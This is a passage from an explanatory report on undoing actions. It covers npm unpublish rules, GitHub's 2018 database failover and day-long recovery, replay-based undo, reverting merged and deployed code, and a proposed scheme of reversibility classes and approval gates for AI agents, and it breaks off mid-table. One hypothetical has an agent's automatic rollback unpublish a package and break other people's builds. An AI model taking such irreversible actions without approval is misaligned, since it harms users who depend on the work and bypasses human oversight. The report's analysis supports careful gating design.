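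A dependent can also block withdrawal even if it has no practical use. In December 2023 a group of programmers published, as a joke, a package called "everything" that depended on all of npm's roughly 2.5 million packages. One participant recounts in *The package that broke npm (accidentally)* that they had divided the list among 3,246 smaller packages and set each dependency to accept any version. npm therefore treated every version of every package as having a dependent, and authors could not withdraw their packages until GitHub, which runs npm, removed the group's packages in January.

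People had tried the same thing in March 2016, days after npm announced its first rule. Staff removed those packages, and npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) explained that they did not count as valid dependents. The later automatic check did not separate such packages from valid dependents the way human reviewers could. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal for the Python registry PyPI, objects to such rules because anyone can stop a project's owner from deleting it by adding a dependency on it.

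### Repairs that leave the package in place

Once an author can no longer withdraw a package, npm recommends deprecating it. People can still install a deprecated package, but they see a warning from its author whenever they do. For day-count, the company would publish a corrected version 1.0.1 and deprecate 1.0.0 with a message about the holidays. The original action is now compensable. Existing programs keep working, but they keep using the faulty version until somebody replaces it.

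How quickly that happens depends partly on which versions the dependents specify. In another of npm's 2016 examples, most dependents of a faulty version 1.0.0 specify "^1.0.0", which means that version or a later compatible one. The author publishes 1.0.1, and because every dependent can use it, withdrawing 1.0.0 is safe again and npm support agrees to delete it. The left-pad replacement failed because line-numbers required exactly version 0.0.3.

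Deprecation also works only if somebody reads the warning. Woodruff and Challande describe how the maintainers of the Python package codecov deleted it in April 2023, long after deprecating it. The deletion still broke many users' automated builds, because the warnings had gone into logs where few people saw them.

The company might prefer to replace the faulty day-count 1.0.0 with corrected code under the same number, but npm permanently forbids this, even after a withdrawal. npm's *Incident report* (2018) argues that reusing a version number is worse than removing the package, because a missing package causes a visible failure, while a replaced one silently puts different code into every program that installs it. Even a well-meant correction to day-count could change somebody's payroll without notice, and an attacker could use the same method to distribute malware.

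The incident behind that report shows that restoring a withdrawn package can also become harder with time. In January 2018 an npm employee mistook a legitimate author for a spammer and deleted the author's 102 packages. npm began restoring them 41 minutes later, but other people had already published new packages under 11 of the names. Ten of these were exact copies of the originals, and the eleventh contained text from the Bible. The other 91 packages were restored within 96 minutes of the deletion, but the 11 took almost three and a half hours. npm responded by blocking the reuse of deleted names for 24 hours, so that staff could restore a package before anyone else took its name.

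### What other registries do

The OpenSSF guide discusses the same four measures as npm's rule: age, downloads, dependents and the number of maintainers. Denbraver leaves the thresholds to each registry and advises combining download counts with other criteria. The guide also recommends that administrators keep the power to remove malicious or illegal packages, even if doing so breaks other software.

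Denbraver describes yanking as one alternative to deletion. Installers avoid a yanked version unless no other version fits the request, so new users get a better version, and anyone who needs exactly the old one can still install it. If Koçulu had yanked left-pad instead of withdrawing it, line-numbers would still have received version 0.0.3.

Registries differ in how much dependents limit withdrawal. The Rust language's registry, crates.io, lets owners delete any package less than 72 hours old (Bieniek, 2025, *crates.io*). Dependents matter only after that, when the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication. npm is stricter in the first three days, because even one public dependent prevents withdrawal.

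PyPI did not restrict deletion in October 2024, when Woodruff and Challande proposed a 72-hour limit for everything except pre-release versions. They rejected a rule based on whether other projects depend on a package, partly because PyPI often can't tell what a project depends on without running its code. They also rejected a rule based on download counts, which can be low for a specialised package that some older system needs. The proposal ended in September 2025 without a decision on its merits, because participants in the discussion had concluded that Python's formal proposal process might be the wrong place to set PyPI's policy.

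### Withdrawal by an agent

Publishing a package only adds something to the registry, so a developer could accurately label a publishing tool non-destructive under the MCP hints. A rollback scheme like the one in *Revisable by Design* might then treat unpublishing as the inverse of publishing and run it automatically when the user's instructions change. If other people already depend on the package, the agent would break their builds, as the removal of left-pad did on a larger scale. Unpublishing would also be irreversible, because npm does not let authors undo it.

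An agent's runtime should therefore treat an undo as a new action and send it through its own approval gate. npm's rule checks for dependents at the right time, when somebody asks to withdraw a package. But when a gate has to approve publication, there is no way to know when the first dependent will appear, so it makes more sense to ask a human before publishing packages that people are likely to adopt quickly.

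npm has recently made that easier. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced a queue in which a new version waits until a human maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. An automated process can put a version in the queue without that login. If the maintainer rejects the version, npm removes it before the public can install it.

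Staging is still optional, but an owner can now require it for a particular program. In September 2026 npm added access tokens (credentials that programs use in place of a password) that can stage new versions but not publish them directly. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), npm also plans to block direct publishing by tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, starting in January 2027. Automated workflows that the owner has registered with npm will still be able to publish without a human, through a feature called trusted publishing, unless the owner restricts them to staging.

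These announcements cover automated publishing in general and do not mention AI agents, but the same rules apply to an agent that publishes with a token. A stage-only token would have held day-count in the queue on Monday morning, although the maintainer would still have had to notice that the holidays were wrong. An agent with such a token can still deprecate a sound version or move the labels that determine which version people install by default.

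## Reversing a database failover: GitHub in 2018

Withdrawing a package can break other programs, but the package stays as its author left it. In a busy database, people keep changing the same records, so reversing an earlier change can erase their later work. The code-hosting site GitHub faced this problem on October 21, 2018, after automated software moved its main databases from the US East Coast to the West Coast. The software was conventional automation, not an AI agent, but it moved the databases without asking anyone. Many approval gates let agents do the same when an action looks easy to reverse, as this one did.

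### Primary and replica databases

GitHub keeps its issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and login data in clusters, which are groups of MySQL database servers. *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (2018), published four months before the outage, explains how they work. Each cluster has one primary, the only server that accepts writes (new or changed records). The other servers are replicas, which copy the primary's changes and answer requests to read data. A primary can confirm a write to a user before replicas in a distant data centre have copied it.

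If the primary fails, users can't save anything to that cluster until another server replaces it. A program called Orchestrator therefore promotes a replica to primary, a step known as failover. This usually kept the interruption to between 10 and 13 seconds, which leaves no time to consult an engineer. Copies of Orchestrator run in several data centres, and a majority of the copies must agree before it acts. No single data centre has a majority, so if one loses its connection, the others can still replace its primaries.

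GitHub knew that, with this design, programs inside the isolated data centre could keep writing to the old primary while the new one accepted writes elsewhere. Engineers call this a split brain, because two servers act as the primary and their copies of the data diverge. GitHub was working on a way to shut down an isolated primary quickly, but considered it very expensive to rule out split brains altogether.

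### The failover and the first hour

At 22:52 UTC on October 21, routine work to replace failing optical equipment cut the link between GitHub's main East Coast data centre and its East Coast network hub. The link came back after 43 seconds, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). By then, the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud had formed a majority and begun promoting West Coast servers. As soon as the link returned, GitHub's applications started sending writes to the new primaries.

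Orchestrator had worked as configured. But the old primaries had accepted several seconds of writes that never reached the West Coast, so each coast now held data that the other lacked.

Monitoring systems raised the first alerts at 22:54. By 23:02 engineers had found that many clusters were in an unexpected arrangement and that Orchestrator listed only West Coast servers. They blocked new software deployments at 23:07. At 23:13 they called in more database engineers, who began working out how to make the East Coast servers primaries again.

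In its entry for 23:13, GitHub wrote that the West Coast had taken nearly 40 minutes of new writes "by this point". Only 21 minutes had passed since the break, so the figure presumably refers to a somewhat later time, when the engineers settled on a plan. GitHub also referred to "30+ minutes" of data in the same entry.

The old primaries had none of this data. If GitHub had sent its applications back to them, every issue or pull request users had opened since the failover would have disappeared from the site. GitHub also couldn't copy the new writes to the East Coast first, because the stranded writes there blocked replication. Shlomi Noach, the GitHub engineer who wrote Orchestrator, explains why in *Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind* (2019). MySQL numbers new records automatically, and both sides had continued from the same number. If each side has given 5001 to a different issue,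 the old primary can't accept the other side's record 5001.

GitHub couldn't stay on the West Coast either. The applications still ran on the East Coast, and most of their database calls now had to cross the country and back, which took longer than the applications could handle. Noach writes that the team had expected a split brain in such a failover, but hadn't expected to have to move back.

GitHub decided to protect the data that users had already saved, even though this would make the site unusable for many of them for hours.

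### A day of recovery

The engineers planned to rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, let them catch up with those on the West Coast, and only then move the primaries back. They also paused GitHub Pages website builds and webhooks, the automatic messages that notify other programs of activity on GitHub.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the break | State of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 23:19 | 27 minutes | Engineers decide to pause webhooks and Pages builds |
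| 00:41 | 1 h 49 min | Restoration from backups is under way |
| 06:51 | 7 h 59 min | Several East Coast clusters are copying new writes from the West Coast |
| 11:12 | 12 h 20 min | All primaries are back on the East Coast, but dozens of replicas are hours behind |
| 16:24 | 17 h 32 min | The replicas have caught up, and GitHub restores the original arrangement |
| 23:03 | 24 h 11 min | GitHub finishes the backlog and declares the service healthy |

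GitHub backed up its databases every four hours and tested the restore procedure at least daily. But the backups totaled several terabytes and were stored remotely, and GitHub had never had to rebuild a whole cluster from them.

Shortly before 7 a.m., the engineers expected to finish in two hours. Then people in Europe and the United States started their working day, which gave the replicas more writes to copy. By 13:15 the replicas were falling further behind, and they caught up only after GitHub added more servers to share the load. The failover was therefore still getting harder to reverse while engineers were reversing it.

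Engineers had paused webhooks only to delay messages, but the pause also caused some to be lost. More than five million webhook events were waiting when GitHub restarted delivery. About 200,000 messages had passed an internal expiry time that nobody had checked, and the system dropped them before engineers noticed and extended the limit.

GitHub saved the logs of the stranded East Coast writes to deal with them separately. One of the busiest clusters had 954 such writes. When GitHub published its analysis nine days after the incident, engineers were still sorting the writes into those that software could merge automatically and those that required contacting the user. They had already found that users had repeated some of them. The company reported that it ultimately lost no user data, although Noach writes that the team was prepared to lose the stranded writes after auditing them.

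### When moving back became expensive

The failover stopped being exactly reversible when a West Coast primary accepted its first write from a user, which happened before the first alert. The applications switched over as soon as the link returned, so this was probably within about a minute of the break.

Moving back would still have been fairly easy for a few minutes. If engineers had understood the problem at 22:54 and sent the applications back to the old primaries, they would have had to reconcile a minute or two of West Coast writes, much as they later did with the stranded East Coast writes, and then rebuild the West Coast copies while the site ran normally.

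The 954 stranded writes give a rough idea of how quickly the failover became harder to reverse. They accumulated in at most 43 seconds, so the cluster was taking at least 22 writes a second, or about 1,300 a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would add more than 50,000 writes on this cluster alone. The struggling site may have taken fewer, but still far too many to check by hand. At some point between the first alert and the engineers' decision to rebuild, the burden of reversing the failover grew beyond what GitHub would accept, though no single event marked the change.

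Requiring Orchestrator to get approval before failing over would probably have helped in this case, because the link would have returned before anyone answered, and the old primaries would have carried on. But if the data centre had been destroyed, users would have been unable to save anything while GitHub waited for a person to respond.

GitHub had already tried requiring human approval for failovers. In September 2012, a change to the database overloaded the primary, and automated software moved the primary role to a server that hadn't yet loaded its usual data into memory. That server performed so poorly that the software moved the role back. *GitHub availability this week* (2012) reports that anyone on the operations team, if asked about such a failover, would have answered with "a resounding no". GitHub then allowed only its staff to start a failover of the main database, but by June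 2018 failover was automatic again.

The 2012 incident also caused harm that repairing the database could not undo. On the second day, an out-of-date server acted as primary for seven minutes, and mismatched record numbers made 16 private repositories accessible to outsiders. GitHub corrected the records and contacted the owners.

### What GitHub changed

After the 2018 outage, GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting a primary in another region, mainly because its applications couldn't work with a primary that far away. The Orchestrator release notes *Changes since v.3.0.14* describe a new setting for this, PreventCrossRegionMasterFailover. With it on, Orchestrator abandons the promotion if the failed primary's region has no suitable server. Orchestrator can still change the primary within a region without approval, which GitHub considers generally safe. GitHub also planned to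 cause failures deliberately to test its assumptions about them.

A second remedy made a split brain easier to repair. GitHub's gh-mysql-rewind tool compares the lists of transactions (groups of changes that a database saves together) on the two primaries. In Noach's example, both have transactions 1 to 5000 from before the break, but the old primary also has 5001 to 5042. MySQL's logs can store each record as it was before and after every change, so the tool can generate the opposite of each extra change and apply these opposites in reverse order. The old primary can then rejoin the cluster as a replica.

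In the slides for the talk *MySQL Un-split brain aka Move Back in Time via gh-mysql-rewind* (2019), Noach expects this to take minutes instead of hours. The tool can't reverse changes to the structure of tables, and it works on one server at a time. It also removes the 42 extra transactions from the server, so somebody still has to decide what to do for the users who made them.

### Rewind, repair and replay

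A more general method keeps the later work instead of choosing which side's work to remove. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built it into an e-mail server, for operators who discover a mistake after people have continued using the system. It has three steps:

1. Rewind: restore the whole system, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: fix the fault, in whatever way the operator chooses.
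3. Replay: run the users' later operations again on the repaired system.

An ordinary backup covers only the first two steps and loses everything that users did after the snapshot. The third step needs a record of what users asked for, so Brown and Patterson put a program between the users and the mail server to log each request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one". A log of the resulting disk changes would not work, because replaying it would copy the original errors back over the repair.

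The requests must also refer to messages by identifiers that stay valid after the repair. Mail servers often identify a message by its position in a folder, so "delete message 12" could delete the wrong message after a repair has restored a missing one. The system therefore gives every message a permanent identifier.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. an administrator installs a faulty spam filter, which discards genuine invoices and lets a fraudulent one through. When somebody notices at noon, the administrator rewinds the server to 9 a.m., corrects the filter and replays the morning's activity from the log. The genuine invoices now arrive, because the log recorded them before the filter could discard them. The replay also repeats any filing or deleting of messages that users did that morning.

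The corrected filter also removes the fraudulent invoice, but an employee may have read it at ten and paid it. Replay can't change what the employee saw or recover the money. To detect such cases, the system keeps a fingerprint of everything it showed to users and compares it with what they would see after the replay. If a message that somebody could see has changed or disappeared, the system puts an explanation and an apology in that person's mailbox. It doesn't report messages that the replay adds, since recovering them is the purpose of the repair.

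Decisions that users based on the old contents are harder to handle. If the repair changes the text of a message that someone had read and deleted, that person might now want to keep it. Brown and Patterson have the system cancel the deletion, tell the user and let them decide. They do this mainly for operations that destroy or overwrite data, where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

They also found a way to keep one kind of mistake reversible for longer. When a misconfigured server rejects a message, the sender normally gets a failure notice and may react to it, perhaps by telephoning instead. If the sender has received a final notice, the system won't deliver the message during replay, because it can't tell what the sender has done since. The system therefore sends a provisional notice at once that it will keep trying, and typically waits four hours before sending the final one. If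 the operator fixes the configuration within that time, the message arrives normally.

### How replay gets slower with delay

Brown and Patterson tested the system with half an hour of simulated peak traffic for 10,000 users. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround that let the operator cancel the rewind. The storage system's own restore function took about eight seconds, but the operator could not cancel it. Replay ran at about 1.3 times the speed of the original traffic, so it took around 23 minutes.

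At that rate, a mistake discovered after three hours of peak traffic would need about 2 hours and 20 minutes of replay. During that time users can read their mail but not change anything, and the system holds new messages until the replay ends. Quieter periods replay faster, and Brown and Patterson thought that reusing connections would make replay much faster. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of the log for 10,000 users, and once the disk is full the operator can no longer replay from an earlier date.

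These tests measured the system without a real fault, a human operator or users who had to read the apologies. The e-mail server is also an easy case because it receives mail for users who expect some messages to arrive late or out of order, and its inventors did not try to unsend messages already sent to the wider internet.

GitHub's stranded writes would have been harder to replay because some users had noticed that their work was missing and had already redone it. A log of users' requests might have let software repeat many of the 954 writes on the West Coast with new record numbers, but replaying every request would have created duplicates. GitHub's engineers had to check for repeated work, and would have had to even with a perfect log.

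## Undoing a code change after it is merged and deployed

Code is probably what agents produce most, and it is the standard example of reversible work because version control keeps every earlier version. But after a change is merged and deployed, restoring the old code may not be enough to undo it, because other code, running servers and stored data can come to depend on the new version.

Suppose a coding agent works on the ordering system of an online shop. Customers type phone numbers in many styles, so the agent adds a function, clean_phone, that puts them all in one format. The agent also renames the field that stores the number from "phone" to "contact_number". The function has a bug that cuts off extensions, so a courier who rings an office reaches the switchboard instead of the customer. The work needed to undo the change depends on how far it has progressed when somebody notices the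 bug.

| Stage | What undoing requires | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unmerged branch | Closing the pull request | The person who gave the agent the task |
| Merged | A new commit that reverses the change | Whoever approves changes to the main branch |
| Built on by later commits | Reversing the change and adapting the later code | Also the authors of the later code |
| Deployed | Putting the previous version back on every server | Whoever runs the service |
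| Writing data in a new format | Converting the new records, or keeping software that can read them | Also the teams whose programs use the records |

### Before the merge

The agent writes its change on a branch, a separate line of development, and opens a pull request to merge it into the main branch, from which the shop builds its software. Before the merge, closing the pull request undoes the change completely unless another developer has already based work on the branch.

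Many agent code changes are not merged, and others are revised first. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests that records which agent opened each one, and found that maintainers had merged about 24,000 of its 33,596 agent pull requests (71%). *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged agent pull requests and found that 45% had changed between submission and merging. Nearly half of those revisions fixed bugs.

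The missing extensions are easiest to find during code review, but often no person comments on the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 58% of the agent pull requests with a recorded review had reviews only from AI tools, and 8% only from people. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

### Reverting a merged change

After the merge, developers usually undo the change with Git's revert command, which adds a new commit with the opposite effect. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) explains how Git keeps everyone's later work. Git starts from the version just after the agent's change and combines the differences that lead back to the version before the change with those that lead forward to the current version. The result is the current project without the agent's change, which the planning section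 called e[s].

If both sets of differences affect the same lines, Git can't combine them. For example, a colleague might have edited the agent's call to clean_phone to also account for the customer's country. The revert would delete that line and the colleague's edit would keep it in a new form, so Git reports a text conflict and a person has to choose. Resolving the conflict takes time, but at least somebody knows about the problem.

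Reverting a change can also break later code in other files without causing a merge conflict. Suppose another colleague has written a refund page that calls clean_phone, in a file the agent never touched. Git deletes the function without reporting a conflict. In some programming languages, the project then fails to build and people notice at once, but in others the refund page fails only when a customer opens it. Somebody has to find every call to the function and agree on a replacement with the people who wrote the calls. A search will find most of the calls within one company's code.

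How easily a change can be undone also depends on what else the agent put in the same patch. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) write in *AtomicCommitBench* that coding agents often end a session with a single patch that mixes new features, bug fixes and configuration changes. If the patch with clean_phone also corrected the shop's delivery charges, reverting it would bring the wrong charges back. Lin and colleagues combined the commits from 800 real series into larger patches and asked four agents to split them up again. Almost all of the resulting histories were technically valid, but the best agent's grouping scored 0.46, where 1 means the developers' own grouping and 0 means no better than chance. Developers can reasonably group the same changes differently, so a score below 1 isn't necessarily a failure.

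### The faulty-merge trap

Reverting a whole merged branch can cause problems later, when somebody tries to merge a corrected version. Torvalds and Hamano (2008), in *How to revert a faulty merge*, describe the trap in one of Git's own guides. In the shop, it would work like this:

1. A maintainer merges the agent's branch, which contains two commits.
2. Somebody finds the fault and reverts the merge, which removes both commits' changes from the code.
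3. The agent adds a third commit to the branch to correct the fault.
4. The maintainer merges the branch again, and only the third commit's changes arrive.

Git does not reapply the first two commits because its history still lists them as merged. The revert undid their changes to the files but left the commits in the history. If the correction edits lines that the revert removed, Git reports a conflict. If the correction is in a new file, the merge succeeds and the main branch receives a correction to a function that it no longer has.

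The remedy is to revert the revert before merging again. But if the agent has rebuilt its branch from scratch, this causes conflicts, and an ordinary merge is correct. In a message to Git's mailing list, *Regarding howto/revert-a-faulty-merge.txt*, Yorav-Raphael (2024) points out that people may find it hard to remember the extra step. An agent that picks up the branch weeks later would also need to know that somebody had reverted the first merge. A project can avoid this problem by squashing every pull request into one ordinary commit, but then it can't revert parts of the pull request separately.

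### How often old changes still reverse cleanly

Two groups of researchers have undone merged pull requests to create practice tasks for coding agents. Their figures are the closest available measure of how well reverting works after other people have changed the code.

In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 621 merged bug fixes and tried to bring each bug back in a recent version of the same project. An attempt succeeded only if the tests for the bug failed, the other tests still passed, and all tests passed again after a repair. Reversing the original patch worked for 81 of the 621 fixes (13%). Adding a method for locating code that had moved, and then a coding agent with up to four attempts, raised the total to 500 (81%).

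Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, turned 350 code changes from three Kotlin projects into tasks. Of these changes, 146 reversed cleanly, with the share ranging from 21% in one project to 56% in another. In a further project, Tracy, developers had renamed a package, so all 213 production files differed from their versions three months earlier, and almost none of the older patches could still be reversed. Nobody could have predicted this from the patches, because the rename had nothing to do with them.

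Both groups reversed patches directly instead of using Git's revert command, which handles renamed files better and would probably have succeeded more often. Neither group breaks its results down by the age of the change.

The results also suggest that agents can do much of a difficult revert, though not reliably. Kozyrev and colleagues had a language model reconstruct the old code where direct reversal failed. A later check found defects in 56 of 280 tasks. In some, the model had deleted an import that the remaining code still needed, and in others it had removed the only call to a function but left the function behind. Of the defective tasks, 36 had already passed validation, partly because validation checked for failing tests, and a project that doesn't compile fails them all. A team that wanted a working program would notice a missing import immediately, and the leftover functions would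 mostly be clutter.

### Rolling back deployed code

Reverting a commit undoes the change in the repository, but the servers keep running the faulty version until somebody deploys again. A rollback puts the previous version back on the servers but leaves the fault in the repository, so the next release will bring it back unless somebody also reverts the commit. The rollback also removes every other change in the same release, including ones that customers may already be using.

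The speed of a rollback depends on how the change was deployed. *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a typical rolling deployment that replaces at most a third of the servers at a time, so that the others can keep serving customers. A rollback has to replace the updated servers again. In a blue/green deployment, the old version stays available on a second full set of servers, so the company can quickly send customers back to it. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* notes that this costs more while both sets are running. Once the company shuts down the old set, it can no longer roll back this quickly.

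Software can also roll back a release automatically if a check fails, without waiting for a person to agree. This helps only if the fault shows up quickly. In a blog post, Marc Brooker (2022) points out that releasing software in stages assumes problems will become visible during the waits between stages. A check for crashes would find nothing wrong with clean_phone, and the first complaint may come days later, when a courier tries to ring an office.

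### Data that the old version cannot read

A change to the colour of a button can run for years and still be easy to roll back. The phone change stops being easy to roll back with the first order, when the new version saves a phone number under "contact_number". If the shop then rolls back, the old version will look under "phone" and find nothing, so the courier, who was previously missing only the extension, will have no number for that order.

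AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls a change of protocol, meaning the way programs store or exchange data, the most common reason a deployment can't be rolled back. Such changes can look trivial to a reviewer. In one example, servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and a developer raises the interval to ten. During the deployment, servers with the old version receive no signal from the updated servers for more than five seconds, treat them as failed and close the connection.

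Amazon's solution is two-phase deployment, which splits the change into two releases. The first, Prepare, teaches every server to read the new format but keeps writing the old one. The second, Activate, starts writing the new format. For the renamed field, with a clean-up release at the end, the sequence would be:

| Release | Saves the number under | Can read | Can safely return to |
|---|---|---|---|
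| Original | phone | phone | – |
| Prepare | phone | phone and contact_number | Original |
| Activate | contact_number | phone and contact_number | Prepare |
| Clean-up | contact_number | contact_number | Activate |

Suppose the shop activates the new field at noon and finds a problem at two. It can return to Prepare, which reads orders from before and after noon, but not to Original, which would not find the phone numbers on the newer orders. AWS therefore waits between the two phases, usually for a few days, to make sure it won't need the original version again.

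AWS also checks that every server has received Prepare, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. A server that missed the update could not read the new orders. Before the clean-up release, the shop must rewrite every old record under the new name.

The shop can return to Original only until Activate saves its first order. Two-phase deployment lets the shop choose when this happens and provides a natural place for an approval gate. An agent could deploy Prepare without asking, and a person could approve Activate after checking the servers and the waiting time. If the agent puts the whole rename into one release, a person can't approve the second step separately.

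AWS tests whether a rollback works instead of relying on someone's reading of the code. In a test environment with simulated traffic, engineers deploy the new version to half of the servers, then to all of them, and then return to the old version in the same two stages. This test would expose the problem with the renamed field. But a rollback that passes it would still not restore a customer's phone extension if the stored number is missing its last digits, even if the number's format is readable.

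### Reverts and survival in agents' pull requests

Kraishan followed merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset for 90 days. The revert rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for the agent Devin and 11.5% for people. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the rate for people. These rates are rough, because Kraishan looked for commits with revert-style messages that touched the file each pull request had changed most. Such a commit may have reverted somebody else's change to that file, and the method misses cases where developers removed code without calling it a revert. The agents and people also worked on different tasks, which limits the comparison between them.

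Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They estimated that agents' lines were reverted at 1.42 times the rate of people's lines, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so either rate could be higher. The difference was clearer for bug-fixing commits, which had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's after 180 days.

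Other studies measure survival, the time until a later commit changes or deletes a line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in AIDev, using 88 versions of the analysis to see how much the answer depends on the method. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the choice of statistics.

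For reversibility, the speed at which merged code changes matters more than the comparison between agents and people. Within 14 days of merging, later commits had changed or deleted 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. By the end of 2025, at least five months after merging, the share was 28.0% for agents' lines overall and 34.5% for people's. A revert usually runs into a conflict when somebody has edited one of the lines it needs to remove, so conflicts should become more common as code ages. A revert can also become harder without a conflict, because many other files may come to depend on a line that hasn't changed.

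None of these studies measures how the difficulty of a revert grows with time, and the studies of agents don't report the time to revert. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), an older study of the Linux kernel, found that developers had reverted 2.81% of ordinary patches, with a median delay of 60 days. Researchers could measure the growth in difficulty fairly easily by trying to revert the same pull requests after a day, a week, a month and three months, and running the project's tests each time.

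### Fixing forward

Many teams would "fix forward", which means correcting the fault in a new version and deploying that instead of restoring the old one. The shop could change clean_phone so that it keeps extensions, and leave the new field, the refund page and the other later work in place. If teams normally work this way, losing the ability to roll back may matter little.

In his and Hamano's guide, Torvalds advises developers to avoid reverting a merge if they can, and to find the faulty commit and fix or revert that alone. Agents also reduce the effort of fixing faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% received a later pull request that fixed a fault in them. In 70% of those cases, the agent that opened the original pull request also opened the fix. However, Xia and Miller, who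 counted changed lines instead of pull requests, found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to lines that agents wrote.

Many faults don't need a rollback. For example, clean_phone putting a space in the wrong place wouldn't justify one. Whether a rollback is needed depends on how much harm the fault does per hour and how much longer a fix would take than a rollback.

Suppose the shop takes 200 orders an hour and 5% of them include an extension, so the fault destroys ten extensions an hour. The shop loses two or three more during a 15-minute rollback, but 40 more if it takes four hours to find, review and deploy a fix. Few companies would accept a four-hour wait if the fault charged customers twice or showed them each other's addresses.

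Fixing forward is slowest when nobody knows the cause. To roll back, a team only needs to know which release started the problem, but to write a fix, someone has to understand the code. Understanding it can take longer when an agent wrote the change and no person read it closely. The fix must also go through deployment, and skipping the usual stages to save time increases the risk of a second fault. When GitHub fixed forward in 2018, recovery took a day.

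Fixes also arrive late. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes made within 30 days took more than a week. That time includes both noticing the fault and correcting it, and the study didn't count fixes that took longer than 30 days. The delay hardly matters for a harmless fault, but clean_phone would cut off 1,680 extensions in a week if the shop took orders around the clock.

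Neither a rollback nor a fix restores those extensions. Unless the shop kept the numbers as customers typed them, it has to ask each customer again, and some parcels will already have shipped.

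## Undoing agent actions after someone else has worked: the November 2026 experiments

The studies of reverted code show how often people undo changes and how many old patches still reverse, but not what an undo does to a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in November 2026 by running undo procedures on files, Git repositories and databases. In some tests they ran the undo right after the agent's action, and in others a second writer changed the same object before the undo. Little other research exists to compare with their results. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offer any way to roll back.

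### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each.

| Class | Name | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1 | Restorable | The call meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
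| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget that someone approved earlier |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act alone |

Exact restoration requires a saved earlier state, the authority to write it back and no outside observers (see the first section). R1 matters most for approval gates because it is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking for approval or drawing on a budget.

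The class can depend on the circumstances of a call, which the MCP hints don't allow. An agent's rewrite of a paragraph in a private file is R1 if the runtime confirms that it has saved the old version. If saving fails, the same edit becomes R4 and the gate holds it back.

### Restoring a file that a colleague has edited

The file experiment used a short text in four variants, which differed only in character encoding and line endings. Waghmare and Sufi put each variant through four scenarios and tried three recovery policies in each, for a total of 48 observations. The first policy restores the saved copy whatever the file now contains. The second, the unchanged-only guard, restores it only if the file is still exactly as the agent left it, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The third uses a three-way merge to remove the agent's edit and keep everything else.

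| Scenario | Restore the whole file | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file after the agent | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
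| The runtime cannot save the earlier version | The gate withholds the agent's edit | The gate withholds the agent's edit | The gate withholds the agent's edit |

All four variants gave the same result in every cell. These results show how each policy behaves, but not how often people lose work in practice. In the last scenario the agent's edit never ran, so only 36 of the 48 observations involve an actual undo.

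Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. At least one coding agent uses a similar method. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, whose undo command compares the project with a saved snapshot and restores every file that differs. By that description, the command would also discard edits a person had made since the snapshot, even in files the agent never opened.

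Some file systems have the same problem on a larger scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a rollback in ZFS or WAFL, two established file systems, discards every change made after the restored snapshot. The paper's own system, YoloFS, keeps the abandoned versions. A rollback can still remove a colleague's work from the current version, but a user who notices can recover it.

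The choice of policy also determines how long the undo window lasts. With the unchanged-only guard, the window closes after any later edit to the file, while with a merge it closes only after an edit that overlaps the agent's. If ten people are working on a report, someone might edit the file within minutes, but an overlapping edit might never happen.

A guard that stops an undo also leaves the mistake in place until somebody decides what to do. Suppose a gate lets an edit through on Monday so that nobody has to review it. If the guard stops the undo on Friday, someone has to review the edit after all, along with the changes a colleague has made since.

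### How a three-way merge removes one edit

Suppose a notice has two short paragraphs, one about a meeting and one about lunch. An agent wrongly changes the time of the meeting, and a colleague then corrects the price of lunch.

| Version | First paragraph | Second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
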